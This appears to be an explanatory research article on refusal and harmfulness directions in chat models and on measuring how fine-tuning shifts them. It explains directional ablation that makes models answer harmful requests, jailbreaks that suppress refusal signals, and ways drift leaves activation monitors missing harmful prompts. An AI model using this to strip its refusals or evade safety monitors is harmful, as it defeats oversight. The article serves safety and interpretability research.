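# How fine-tuning changes the refusal and harmfulness representations of language models

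## How a chat model represents harmfulness and refusal

A chat model is a large language model that its developers have trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They also train it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or abuse. By examining the numbers inside many openly available models, researchers have found two signals involved in refusal. One tracks whether the model treats a prompt as harmful, and the other triggers the refusal. Fine-tuning, the further training that companies and hobbyists use to adapt a finished model to their own purposes, can alter both signals, and a fine-tuned model may stop refusing altogether. To understand that change, readers need to know what the signals look like before fine-tuning and how good the evidence for them is.

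### The residual stream and the chat template

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, networks that keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revise it through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its values on a particular prompt are the model's activations. In Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, the vector has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

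Within a layer, each token's vector can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. Only the vectors from the last word of a request onward can reflect the whole request, so it matters which token's vector a researcher reads. In a chat model, some of these tokens don't come from the user. Software wraps the user's words in a chat template, which puts a marker before the instruction and a few fixed tokens after it to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These post-instruction tokens are the same for every request, but their vectors can reflect the full instruction, and they come immediately before the model's answer.

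### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave the account of refusal from which most later work starts. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, ran harmful and harmless instructions through them, and recorded the activations at the post-instruction tokens. They then took the difference in means. For layer $l$ and token position $i$ this is

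$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}(p)$ is the residual stream vector for prompt $p$. The result is an arrow from the centre of the harmless prompts to the centre of the harmful ones. Every combination of layer and position yields a candidate, and researchers choose among them by testing on prompts they have held back.

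An arrow between two groups of prompts need not do anything in the model. The groups also differ in vocabulary and topic, and the arrow might reflect only that. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran two causal tests. In one they added the direction to the activations on harmless prompts, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The models began to refuse innocuous requests. In the other test, directional ablation, they removed the direction on harmful prompts:

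$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how far the activation extends along it. The subtraction removes the part of the activation along the direction and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The usual procedure adds the direction at a single layer but ablates it at every layer. After ablation, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused.

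Both results have held up in later work. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeats the two tests and adds a control using WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ablating the direction made the model less likely to refuse open-ended questions but hardly changed the probability that it would pick the correct letter when the questions were multiple-choice. The intervention thus reduced refusal without removing the knowledge needed to answer. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction from one language in which a model has safety training also works in the model's other safety-trained languages.

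Ablation has side effects. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) measured them on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the score of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 61.1 to 52.8 and that of Meta's Llama 3 8B from 52.8 to 48.7, so the direction represents more than refusal.

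### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The difference in means confounds harmfulness with refusal. A well-behaved chat model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so the resulting direction could represent either the harm in the request or the coming refusal. Many researchers assumed that one direction represented both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They had found that models refused harmful instructions much less often when they deleted the post-instruction tokens from the prompt, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared the representations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt,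 in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* locates the centre of the refused harmful instructions and the centre of the accepted harmless ones, both at the last instruction token and at the last token of the prompt. It then checks which centre is closer to the model's mistakes, which are the harmful instructions it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. At the last instruction token, the mistakes tend to group by harmfulness, so accepted harmful instructions are closer to the refused harmful ones. At the last token of the prompt, the mistakes group by whether the model refused, so accepted harmful instructions are closer to the accepted harmless ones. The paper also tests all the post-instruction tokens and the three tokens before them. The last instruction token is the only one where both kinds of mistake group by harmfulness in every model.

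The harmfulness direction is therefore the difference in means at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction is the same difference at the last prompt token. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

How separate harmfulness and refusal are depends partly on the layer, so that figure does not apply throughout the network. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions in Llama 3.1 8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They found that the cosine between the directions peaks around layer 12, then falls through layers 20 to 28. The directions are tightly coupled in the middle layers and come close to perpendicular only in the late ones. The team found the same general structure in five model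 families.

Clustering alone cannot settle what the directions mean, as Zhao and colleagues point out. If the model had misclassified a harmless instruction as harmful by the end of the prompt, it would refuse and its activations would cluster with those of harmful prompts, even without a separate refusal signal. Ordinary steering (adding a direction and watching the output) does not settle the question either. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless prompt also produces a refusal, which would happen if classifying a prompt as harmful led to refusal, or if the two directions represented the same thing.

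### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues designed a reply inversion task in which more perceived harm and more refusal would push the model's answer in opposite directions. The prompt presents the original instruction as something a user wants to do, asks "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and tells the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

In normal conversation a harmful request draws a negative reply and a harmless request draws an agreeable one. Here the pairing is reversed. For a request to make a bomb the correct reply is "Certainly", a word of acceptance, and for a request to make a cake it is "No", a word of refusal. The researchers then steered the model along each direction and recorded whether the reply changed. The typical results were these:

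| Instruction in the question | Reply without steering | Steering | Reply with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

In the cake example, adding the harmfulness direction changes the reply from "No" to "Certainly", meaning the model now rates baking as something that could cause harm. A direction that merely produced refusals could not have this effect, because "Certainly" is an agreeable word. Adding the refusal direction leaves the reply at "No", but this result is weak evidence on its own, since a direction with no influence on the task would also leave the reply unchanged.

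In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction changes "Certainly" to "No", so the direction does influence the reply. A harmfulness signal should have the opposite effect, because more perceived harm should make "Certainly" even more likely. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers words that mean refusal, whereas the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses the request. Because refusal steering did change the reply about the bomb, the claim that the underlying assessment stayed the same is an interpretation, though it is the simplest one that fits all four rows.

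A reader of the authors' online summary objected to calling these replies refusals, because "No" answers the question and a true refusal would mean declining to answer. The reader argued that steering along the refusal direction therefore fails to produce a refusal when it yields a plain "No", which might undermine the idea that the direction mediates refusal at all. The authors replied that they had counted "No" as refusal on purpose, because restricting the model to two words let them set the directions against each other. They said that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, meaning that steering along it brings out words that carry refusal in the given context, and that this may well be shallower than a decision to decline. Without the forced choice, they would expect a mix of outputs that decline to answer and outputs close to "No".

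Accepting this reply means conceding a good deal about what the refusal direction is, but the case for a distinct harmfulness direction still holds, because it rests on the switch from "No" to "Certainly", which the objection does not address. Results from forced answers still need caution. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found the refusal direction less active on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones that the model refused (the same comparison in Qwen3 8B was too weak to be much evidence). A choice between "Certainly" and "No" is similarly narrow, so the direction may behave differently in free conversation.

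*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) further supports the separation. It reused the task with vectors for particular categories of harm, adding each vector only at the tokens of the embedded instruction so that the steering altered the request but not the question about it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a vector for hate and harassment raised the share of "Certainly" replies by 60.6 percentage points, but in ordinary prompting it caused refusals on 1.0% of harmless requests. A vector for illegal activity raised "Certainly" replies by 5.1 points and caused refusals on 7.1%. The vector with the larger effect on judged harm therefore caused fewer refusals, which would be unexpected if judged harm and refusal were one quantity.

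Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that they generally suppress the refusal signal, but that the harmfulness signal stays strong for some of them. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses only the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of the harmful prompts that had got through by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained specifically to detect unsafe content.

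Some jailbreaks don't fit this pattern. Chua and colleagues examined three attacks. Assigning the model a persona suppressed its representation of refusal but not of harmfulness, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. Rewriting the request in milder terms suppressed harmfulness but left the refusal direction active, and the model still complied. This last result is hard to explain if activity along a single refusal direction determines whether a model refuses.

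### Why one direction is a simplification

The difference in means gives one vector per layer and position, no matter how many mechanisms contribute to it. So finding one effective refusal direction is not evidence that there is only one.

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for others by optimisation. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for vectors that meet three conditions: adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone here is the set of all combinations

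$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ mutually perpendicular vectors, leaving out zero, in which every combination has to work as a refusal direction. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone performed worse as dimensions increased, particularly in small models.

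Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When the team ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers, because each layer mixes its inputs. They therefore set a stricter standard called representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts whose answers a judge model classifies as compliant or unsafe. Ablating four or more produced a higher rate than ablating the difference-in-means direction. One weakness is that the team optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction.

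*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) disputes the emphasis on orthogonal directions. It argues that refusal occupies a continuous region of activation space, expressed by many closely related directions, and that requiring those directions to be orthogonal picks out separate concepts and misses the region's shape. On both accounts, a single direction does not fully capture refusal.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a range of jailbreaks and studied how its activations changed between the start and end of training. One dominant direction of change predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions corresponded to recognisable features of the prompts, such as role-play or a hypothetical framing, and some of them contributed to the dominant one.

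*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) does the most to reconcile accounts of one refusal direction with accounts of many, because it shows that a single direction can control refusal without capturing all of it. The paper computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts. The manner of refusing varied, from citing a policy to asking for missing information. Ablation had less uniform effects. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50%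 of the unanswerable or incomplete requests.

Harmfulness raises the same issue. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear classifier for each of 55 subcategories of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, from racial hate to employment scams. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variance among the 55 weight vectors. This suggests that the model has one general sense of harm, but the classifiers all used the same ten harmless prompts for contrast, which may have made their weight vectors more similar. After the researchers removed each classifier's direction, new classifiers could still detect the harm with high accuracy.

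Park and colleagues computed a harm vector for each of 11 categories, using pairs of prompts that differ in little except harmful intent, such as a plan for growing cannabis illegally and one for growing tomatoes. They then subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the general harm direction and tested the remainder. In all three models they tested, adding the remainders for hate and for adult content still made harmless requests seem harmful, while several others had almost no effect. Most remainders also increased the activations' alignment with general harm in later layers, despite being perpendicular to it at the layer where they were added, so the angle at one layer is not enough to predict all of a direction's later effects.

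Other features of the model can also override refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant persona, and its refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%. Adding the refusal direction back at late layers restored only some of the refusals.

Researchers still usually estimate the harmfulness and refusal directions with the difference in means, because it takes little compute and intervening on it changes the model's behavior as intended. It is best read as a summary of several features. Fine-tuning could change some of these features but not others, and a single direction might not reveal this.

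### Fine-tuning and LoRA

These representations develop in stages during training. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of an open model, took harmfulness directions from checkpoints at various points in training and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late in pretraining, before the model had learned to act as an assistant, already had the expected effect, though it was modest. Directions from later stages worked much better. So the model seems to have some representation of harm before it is trained to refuse.

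Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer adds to the residual stream, so the same prompt can produce different activations afterwards. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples of responses that comply with harmful requests, while benign fine-tuning uses harmless task data, such as summaries or solutions to maths problems. Either kind can remove refusal, so a developer who only wants a better summariser may end up with a model that answers requests it used to refuse.

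Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while an addition of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% of that number. Such an addition can change the matrix's output along at most 16 directions. Removing the refusal direction from the output, which gives $W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}W$, takes only a rank-one change, so the low rank of LoRA does not protect refusal.

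The harmfulness signal appears harder to change than refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models refused less often, but their internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests barely changed.

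## How drift is measured and what each measure misses

Researchers measure drift by running the same prompts through the original model and a fine-tuned checkpoint, recording the activations at some layer and token, and computing a number that compares the two sets of vectors. Six such measures are in common use. They respond to different kinds of change, so two teams using different measures can disagree about whether fine-tuning altered the representation of harm or refusal in the same pair of models.

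### The six measures

The cosine compares the old direction with a new estimate of it. Let $r_0$ be the difference in means in the original model and $r_1$ the same difference in the fine-tuned model. Then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r_0^{\top} r_1}{\|r_0\|\,\|r_1\|}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of rotation. Dividing by the two lengths leaves only where the directions point. The cosine therefore can't register a change in how far apart the classes are, how widely the prompts scatter, or where both classes sit.

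Separation, written $d'$, does register distance and scatter. Projecting each activation onto a direction gives every prompt a score. If $m_{\text{harmful}}$ and $m_{\text{harmless}}$ are the mean scores of the two classes and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation,

$$d' = \frac{m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

$d'$ measured along the old direction shows how well the original readout still works, while $d'$ measured along the re-estimated direction shows how well the classes separate in the new model. The two values can differ a lot, so $d'$ is hard to interpret unless the direction is named. Neither value changes when both classes shift by the same amount.

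A frozen probe gives each activation $x$ the score $z = w^{\top}x + b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted on the original model. Its AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same variance, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean, divided by the shared standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it misses drift that adds the same amount to all of them.

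Accuracy at a fixed threshold does depend on that amount. The researcher keeps the original cut-off, usually $z = 0$, and counts how many prompts of each class fall on the correct side:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(z > 0 \mid \text{harmful}) + P(z \le 0 \mid \text{harmless})\big]$$

A low value doesn't identify the cause, because rotation, shrinking, blurring and shift can all produce one.

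Two further measures use whole activations and no chosen direction. The mean Euclidean distance over $N$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\|x_1(p) - x_0(p)\|$$

where $x_0(p)$ and $x_1(p)$ are the activations on prompt $p$ before and after fine-tuning. Researchers often divide each term by $\|x_0(p)\|$. The distance counts every movement equally, whether or not it has anything to do with harm.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Put the activations of each model in a matrix with one row per prompt, and subtract each column's mean. For the resulting matrices $X_0$ and $X_1$, the usual linear version is

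$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X_0^{\top}X_1\|_F^2}{\|X_0^{\top}X_0\|_F\,\|X_1^{\top}X_1\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when prompts that resemble each other in one model also resemble each other in the other. It is largely blind to changes that affect only a small part of the total variance.

### A worked example in two dimensions

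Suppose activations have two coordinates. Harmless prompts centre on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and equally many prompts in each class. The old direction is the first axis, and a monitor flags any prompt whose first coordinate exceeds 2. It catches about 98% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless ones.

Now let fine-tuning change the picture in one of four ways:

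- Rotation moves the harmful mean to (2.83, 2.83).
- Shrinking moves it to (2, 0).
- Blurring leaves both means in place and doubles the standard deviation.
- Shift moves the two means to (−3, 0) and (1, 0).

In the table, each prompt moves with its class mean and keeps the same deviation from it, except under blurring, where the deviation doubles. The $d'$ and AUROC columns use the old direction.

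| Change | Cosine | $d'$ | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at old threshold | Mean distance moved | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.998 | 98% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.71 | 2.83 | 0.977 | 80% | 1.53 | 0.91 |
| Shrinking | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.921 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Blurring | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.921 | 84% | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Shift | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.998 | 16% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

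The cosine changes only under rotation, but rotation affects the separation between the classes least, because $d'$ is still 4 along the new direction. A probe fitted to the new model would work as well as the old probe did on the original model.

Shrinking and blurring give the same cosine, $d'$, AUROC and CKA, because the blurred representations are the shrunken ones scaled up by a factor of two, and none of these measures depends on scale. Detection and false alarm rates at a fixed threshold do distinguish them. Shrinking halves the share of harmful prompts caught and leaves false alarms at 2%, while blurring still catches most harmful prompts but raises false alarms to 16%.

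Shift is the easiest change to miss because the cosine, $d'$, AUROC and CKA all stay the same, even though the monitor goes from catching 98% of harmful prompts to 16%. Only the threshold and the distance change, and the distance alone does not show that the classes are still perfectly distinct.

### Reading a rotation

Tsatsos (2026) tested how much rotation matters in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained harmfulness probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two descendants of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a distilled model, which is a base model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The test prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in the safe request "How can I kill a Python process?"

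The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The angle did not clearly predict the change in AUROC.

Geometry partly explains this. If the classes are round clouds and rotation is the only change, a frozen probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the available separation, as in the worked example, where 0.71 times 4 gives 2.83. For the distilled models, that formula predicts 82 to 86%, but the probes kept 88 to 98%. A probe responds only to movement along its weight vector, so part of the rotation probably lay in directions that don't affect its score. The evidence comes from only four model families, and the pattern did not recur in the chat models, so it is suggestive at best. AUROC is also compressed near 0.9, so a noticeable loss of separation lowers it only slightly.

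Whether a 30-degree rotation is large depends on the baseline. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so almost any pair of related directions looks well preserved by comparison. Comparing the rotation with that of other meaningful directions is more informative. Tsatsos built 38 control directions on the same prompts from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Under distillation, these rotated by amounts comparable to the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. The safety direction's rotation therefore doesn't show that distillation targeted safety.

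The cosine also depends on how the coordinates are scaled, because a few coordinates of the residual stream hold very large values and can dominate it. In one family, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos left out. After he divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, the average cosine was 0.82 and varied little.

### Sampling error that looks like rotation

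Researchers estimate the difference in means from a limited number of prompts, and the small errors in each of its thousands of dimensions add up.

Say the true class means lie a distance $D$ apart, activations have $d$ coordinates with standard deviation $s$ in each, and the researcher uses $n$ prompts per class. Each class mean has an error variance of $s^2/n$ per coordinate, so their difference has $2s^2/n$. Summed over all coordinates, the error has a squared length of about $2ds^2/n$. The estimated direction therefore has a squared length of about $D^2 + 2ds^2/n$. If a second estimate uses different prompts, its error is unrelated to the first and nearly perpendicular to it, so the dot product of the two estimates is only about $D^2$. Dividing gives

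$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{D^2}{D^2 + 2ds^2/n}$$

With $D = 10$, $d = 4096$, $s = 1$ and $n = 128$, the expected cosine is 100/164, or 0.61. Someone who estimated the direction in two identical models, using a different set of 128 prompts per class for each, would find an apparent rotation of about 52 degrees. The expected cosine rises to 0.86 with 512 prompts per class and to 0.96 with 2,048.

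*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) derives the same relation for a single set of prompts split in half, which changes the 2 to a 4. Simulations matched the formula to within 0.0015. The paper studies quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, but the argument holds for any two versions of a model.

The size of the sampling error depends on $D/s$, which papers rarely report. Varshney measured this ratio in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using harmful instructions from AdvBench and ordinary ones from Alpaca, and found values between 33 and 61, depending on the layer. With 256 prompts per class split into halves, that gives an expected cosine of 0.978 to 0.994. Sampling error for this pair of datasets is therefore much smaller than in the example with $D = 10$, and it can explain small deviations from 1 but not a cosine of 0.6. Chhabra and Khalili reported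 a cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions before and after quantization, but didn't say how many prompts they used. Varshney points out that the meaning of such a figure depends on that number.

Using the same prompts in both models removes much of the error, because an unusual prompt pulls both estimates the same way. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the cosine between the estimates is exactly 1. Some error remains because any part of the change that varies from prompt to prompt adds new error to the fine-tuned model's estimate.

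Shared prompts can also make a rotation look smaller than it is. Suppose, in the example with $D = 10$, that fine-tuning rotated the true direction by 90 degrees but did not change each prompt's deviation from its class mean. The shared error would contribute 64 to the dot product, and the measured cosine would be about 64/164, or 0.39, even though the true value is 0.

A split-half test measures how closely two estimates of the same direction agree within a single model. The researcher divides the prompts in two, estimates the direction from each half, and takes the cosine between the two estimates. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses this value as a practical ceiling when comparing two directions. Varshney argues for running the test inside the altered model, since the alteration may have made its activations noisier.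 At 4-bit precision, the cosine with the original refusal direction was 0.965, while the split-half value was 0.980 and varied by about 0.005 between splits, so he concluded that the direction had rotated. At 8-bit precision, the cosine was 0.9999. Because his test could not have detected a drop of less than about 0.01, he reports "no detected movement" rather than claiming that the direction survived.

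Noise also lengthens the estimated direction, which can hide shrinkage. In simulations with 2,048 dimensions and 256 prompts per class, the uncorrected distance between the class means was 5.0 when the true distance was 3.0, and 4.0 when the true distance was 0.5, so a sixfold difference almost disappeared. Subtracting the expected noise contribution from the squared length brought the estimates to 2.99 and 0.44.

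The same error inflates $d'$ when a researcher scores the prompts used to estimate the direction. With $D = 10$ and 128 prompts per class, those prompts would show a separation of about 12.8, while new prompts would show only about 7.8. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure $d'$ along the original direction, the fine-tuned model's own direction, and a third direction estimated on a random half of the prompts. They score the third direction on the other half to guard against this inflation.

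### Frozen probes and old thresholds

When a frozen probe does worse on a fine-tuned model, the information it detected may be gone or encoded differently. Training a new probe on the new activations helps distinguish these cases. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes across 2,520 combinations of model, monitoring task, update, layer and training sample. The updates included LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, safety data or privacy data, as well as several kinds of quantization.

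Quantization barely changed the AUROC of the frozen probes. LoRA lowered the median AUROC by 0.037, and the drop was at least 0.05 in 43% of the LoRA combinations. But in a check of 42 cases, newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A fall in frozen-probe AUROC is therefore evidence of drift, and would suggest erasure only if newly trained probes also performed poorly.

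AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can also understate losses at the strict thresholds that matter more for monitoring. In Duan's results, the median AUROC of the harmfulness probes fell by just 0.024. But at a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Duan's "refusal-compliance" monitor was the most stable of the four, with a median drop of 0.005. But its labels mark whether each XSTest prompt is safe or unsafe, regardless of whether the model refused it, so its stability is little evidence of whether the refusal signal drifted.

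A new probe has thousands of coordinates and only a few hundred prompts to fit, so it can find any surviving difference between the classes, including ones the model doesn't use. High AUROC is also not specific to safety training, since probes on base models that were never aligned separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well.

AUROC also doesn't change when all the scores shift together. In a simulation by Varshney, such a shift left AUROC at exactly 0.804 while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy, but only 17 to 37% when he weakened the signal instead. Regressing the new scores on the old ones distinguishes the two cases, because a pure shift changes the intercept and leaves the slope at 1.

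Probe scores can shift a lot after harmful fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples, with three training runs per model, and applied frozen probes at four depths. AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across the 72 results, which suggests that the probes could still mostly separate the two classes. Accuracy at the original threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 and was 0.60 or lower in 49 of the 72. Accuracy tended to be lower where the scores had shifted further (rank correlation of −0.80).

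The team then reset the threshold using only harmless prompts, so that 5% of them would exceed it. Accuracy improved in many cases but worsened in some, so shift was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

An old threshold can also perform poorly when the model hasn't changed. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On toxic prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark, the same threshold on the same base models caught only 19 to 34%. If a study calibrated a threshold on one dataset before fine-tuning and tested it on another afterwards, this drop would look like drift.

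### The limits of distance and CKA

Euclidean distance works best as a check on whether fine-tuning changed the model at all. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning alone, applied to the same base models, moved activations by only 0.6 to 1.8% of their length and changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.002. He left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether probes still work after a model changes.

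A small relative distance can be large compared with the gap between classes, and its effect on a readout depends on the direction of the movement. If activations have length 100 and the classes lie 10 apart, a 5% movement is half the gap. The same 5% movement may have no effect on a readout if it is perpendicular to the gap.

CKA scores are hard to interpret because they stay the same when the whole activation space is rotated or uniformly rescaled, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains. In the worked example, rotating every activation by 45 degrees about the origin would move the class means to the positions in the rotation row. CKA would be exactly 1, even though the cosine would be 0.71. The model's later layers do not compensate for the rotation unless training changes them too, so a rotation that CKA misses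 could greatly affect its output.

Ignoring rotations is reasonable for CKA's original purpose, which was to compare networks trained from different starting points. Kornblith and colleagues showed that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map can't give meaningful similarities when the activations have more dimensions than there are data points, so they didn't design CKA to ignore all such maps. This limit applies to a fine-tuning study with 128 prompts per class and 4,096-dimensional activations.

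CKA can also fall when nothing relevant has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving one subset of the points far enough in a single direction lowers CKA towards a limit that depends on the original data. This can happen even when the same linear classifier still separates the points with the same margins.

In the worked example, moving the harmful class along the second axis, to (4, 10), then (4, 100) and beyond, lowers CKA towards 0.78. The monitor still catches as many prompts as before because it uses only the first axis. The theorem of Davari and colleagues also shows that a single outlier can bring CKA close to zero in a large dataset. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a linear CKA near zero, and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the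 simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA.

The opposite error, in which CKA stays high even though the harmful and harmless classes have merged, is more worrying for safety work. It can happen because the directions with the most variance dominate CKA. If we add a third axis to the worked example, with a standard deviation of 10, to represent something like topic, and fine-tuning then moves the harmful mean onto the harmless one, $d'$ falls from 4 to 0 and the two classes become indistinguishable, but CKA is still 0.999. Davari and colleagues report that Ding and colleagues found the same problem in real networks, where removing the low-variance components barely affected CKA even when it significantly reduced the accuracy of probes.

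The standard estimate of CKA is also biased upward, and *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) notes that the bias is worst when there are fewer samples than dimensions. For two sets of unrelated noise with 4,096 dimensions and 256 samples, the expected value is about 0.94. Real activations concentrate in fewer dimensions, which reduces the bias, but a CKA of 0.95 from a few hundred prompts may still be very weak evidence that two sets of activations are similar.

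*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a debiased version of CKA for which a value near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce. A simple check is to shuffle the prompts in one model so that the rows no longer match, which should bring the score close to zero. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, the shuffled score was at most 0.00054. Debiasing doesn't remove the error completely. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no estimator of CKA can be free of bias in general, and offers a related distance that can be estimated without bias.

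The choice of estimator matters when CKA is part of a training objective. *AnchorRep* (2026) uses CKA to train a defence for Llama 3 8B in batches of four. Replacing the biased estimate with a debiased one left attack success at 3% or below but cut refusals on OR-Bench's borderline prompts from 67.9% to 1.6%.

### Positions, prompts and judges

The choice of layer and token is one part of an experiment's design that can cause errors in every measure. Chhabra and colleagues selected the most effective candidate for the refusal direction in each of five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In all five, the best candidate's layer, token position or both had changed. In a medical version of Llama 2, for instance, the best candidate moved from layer 14 and the last token of the prompt to layer 13 and the fifth token from the end.

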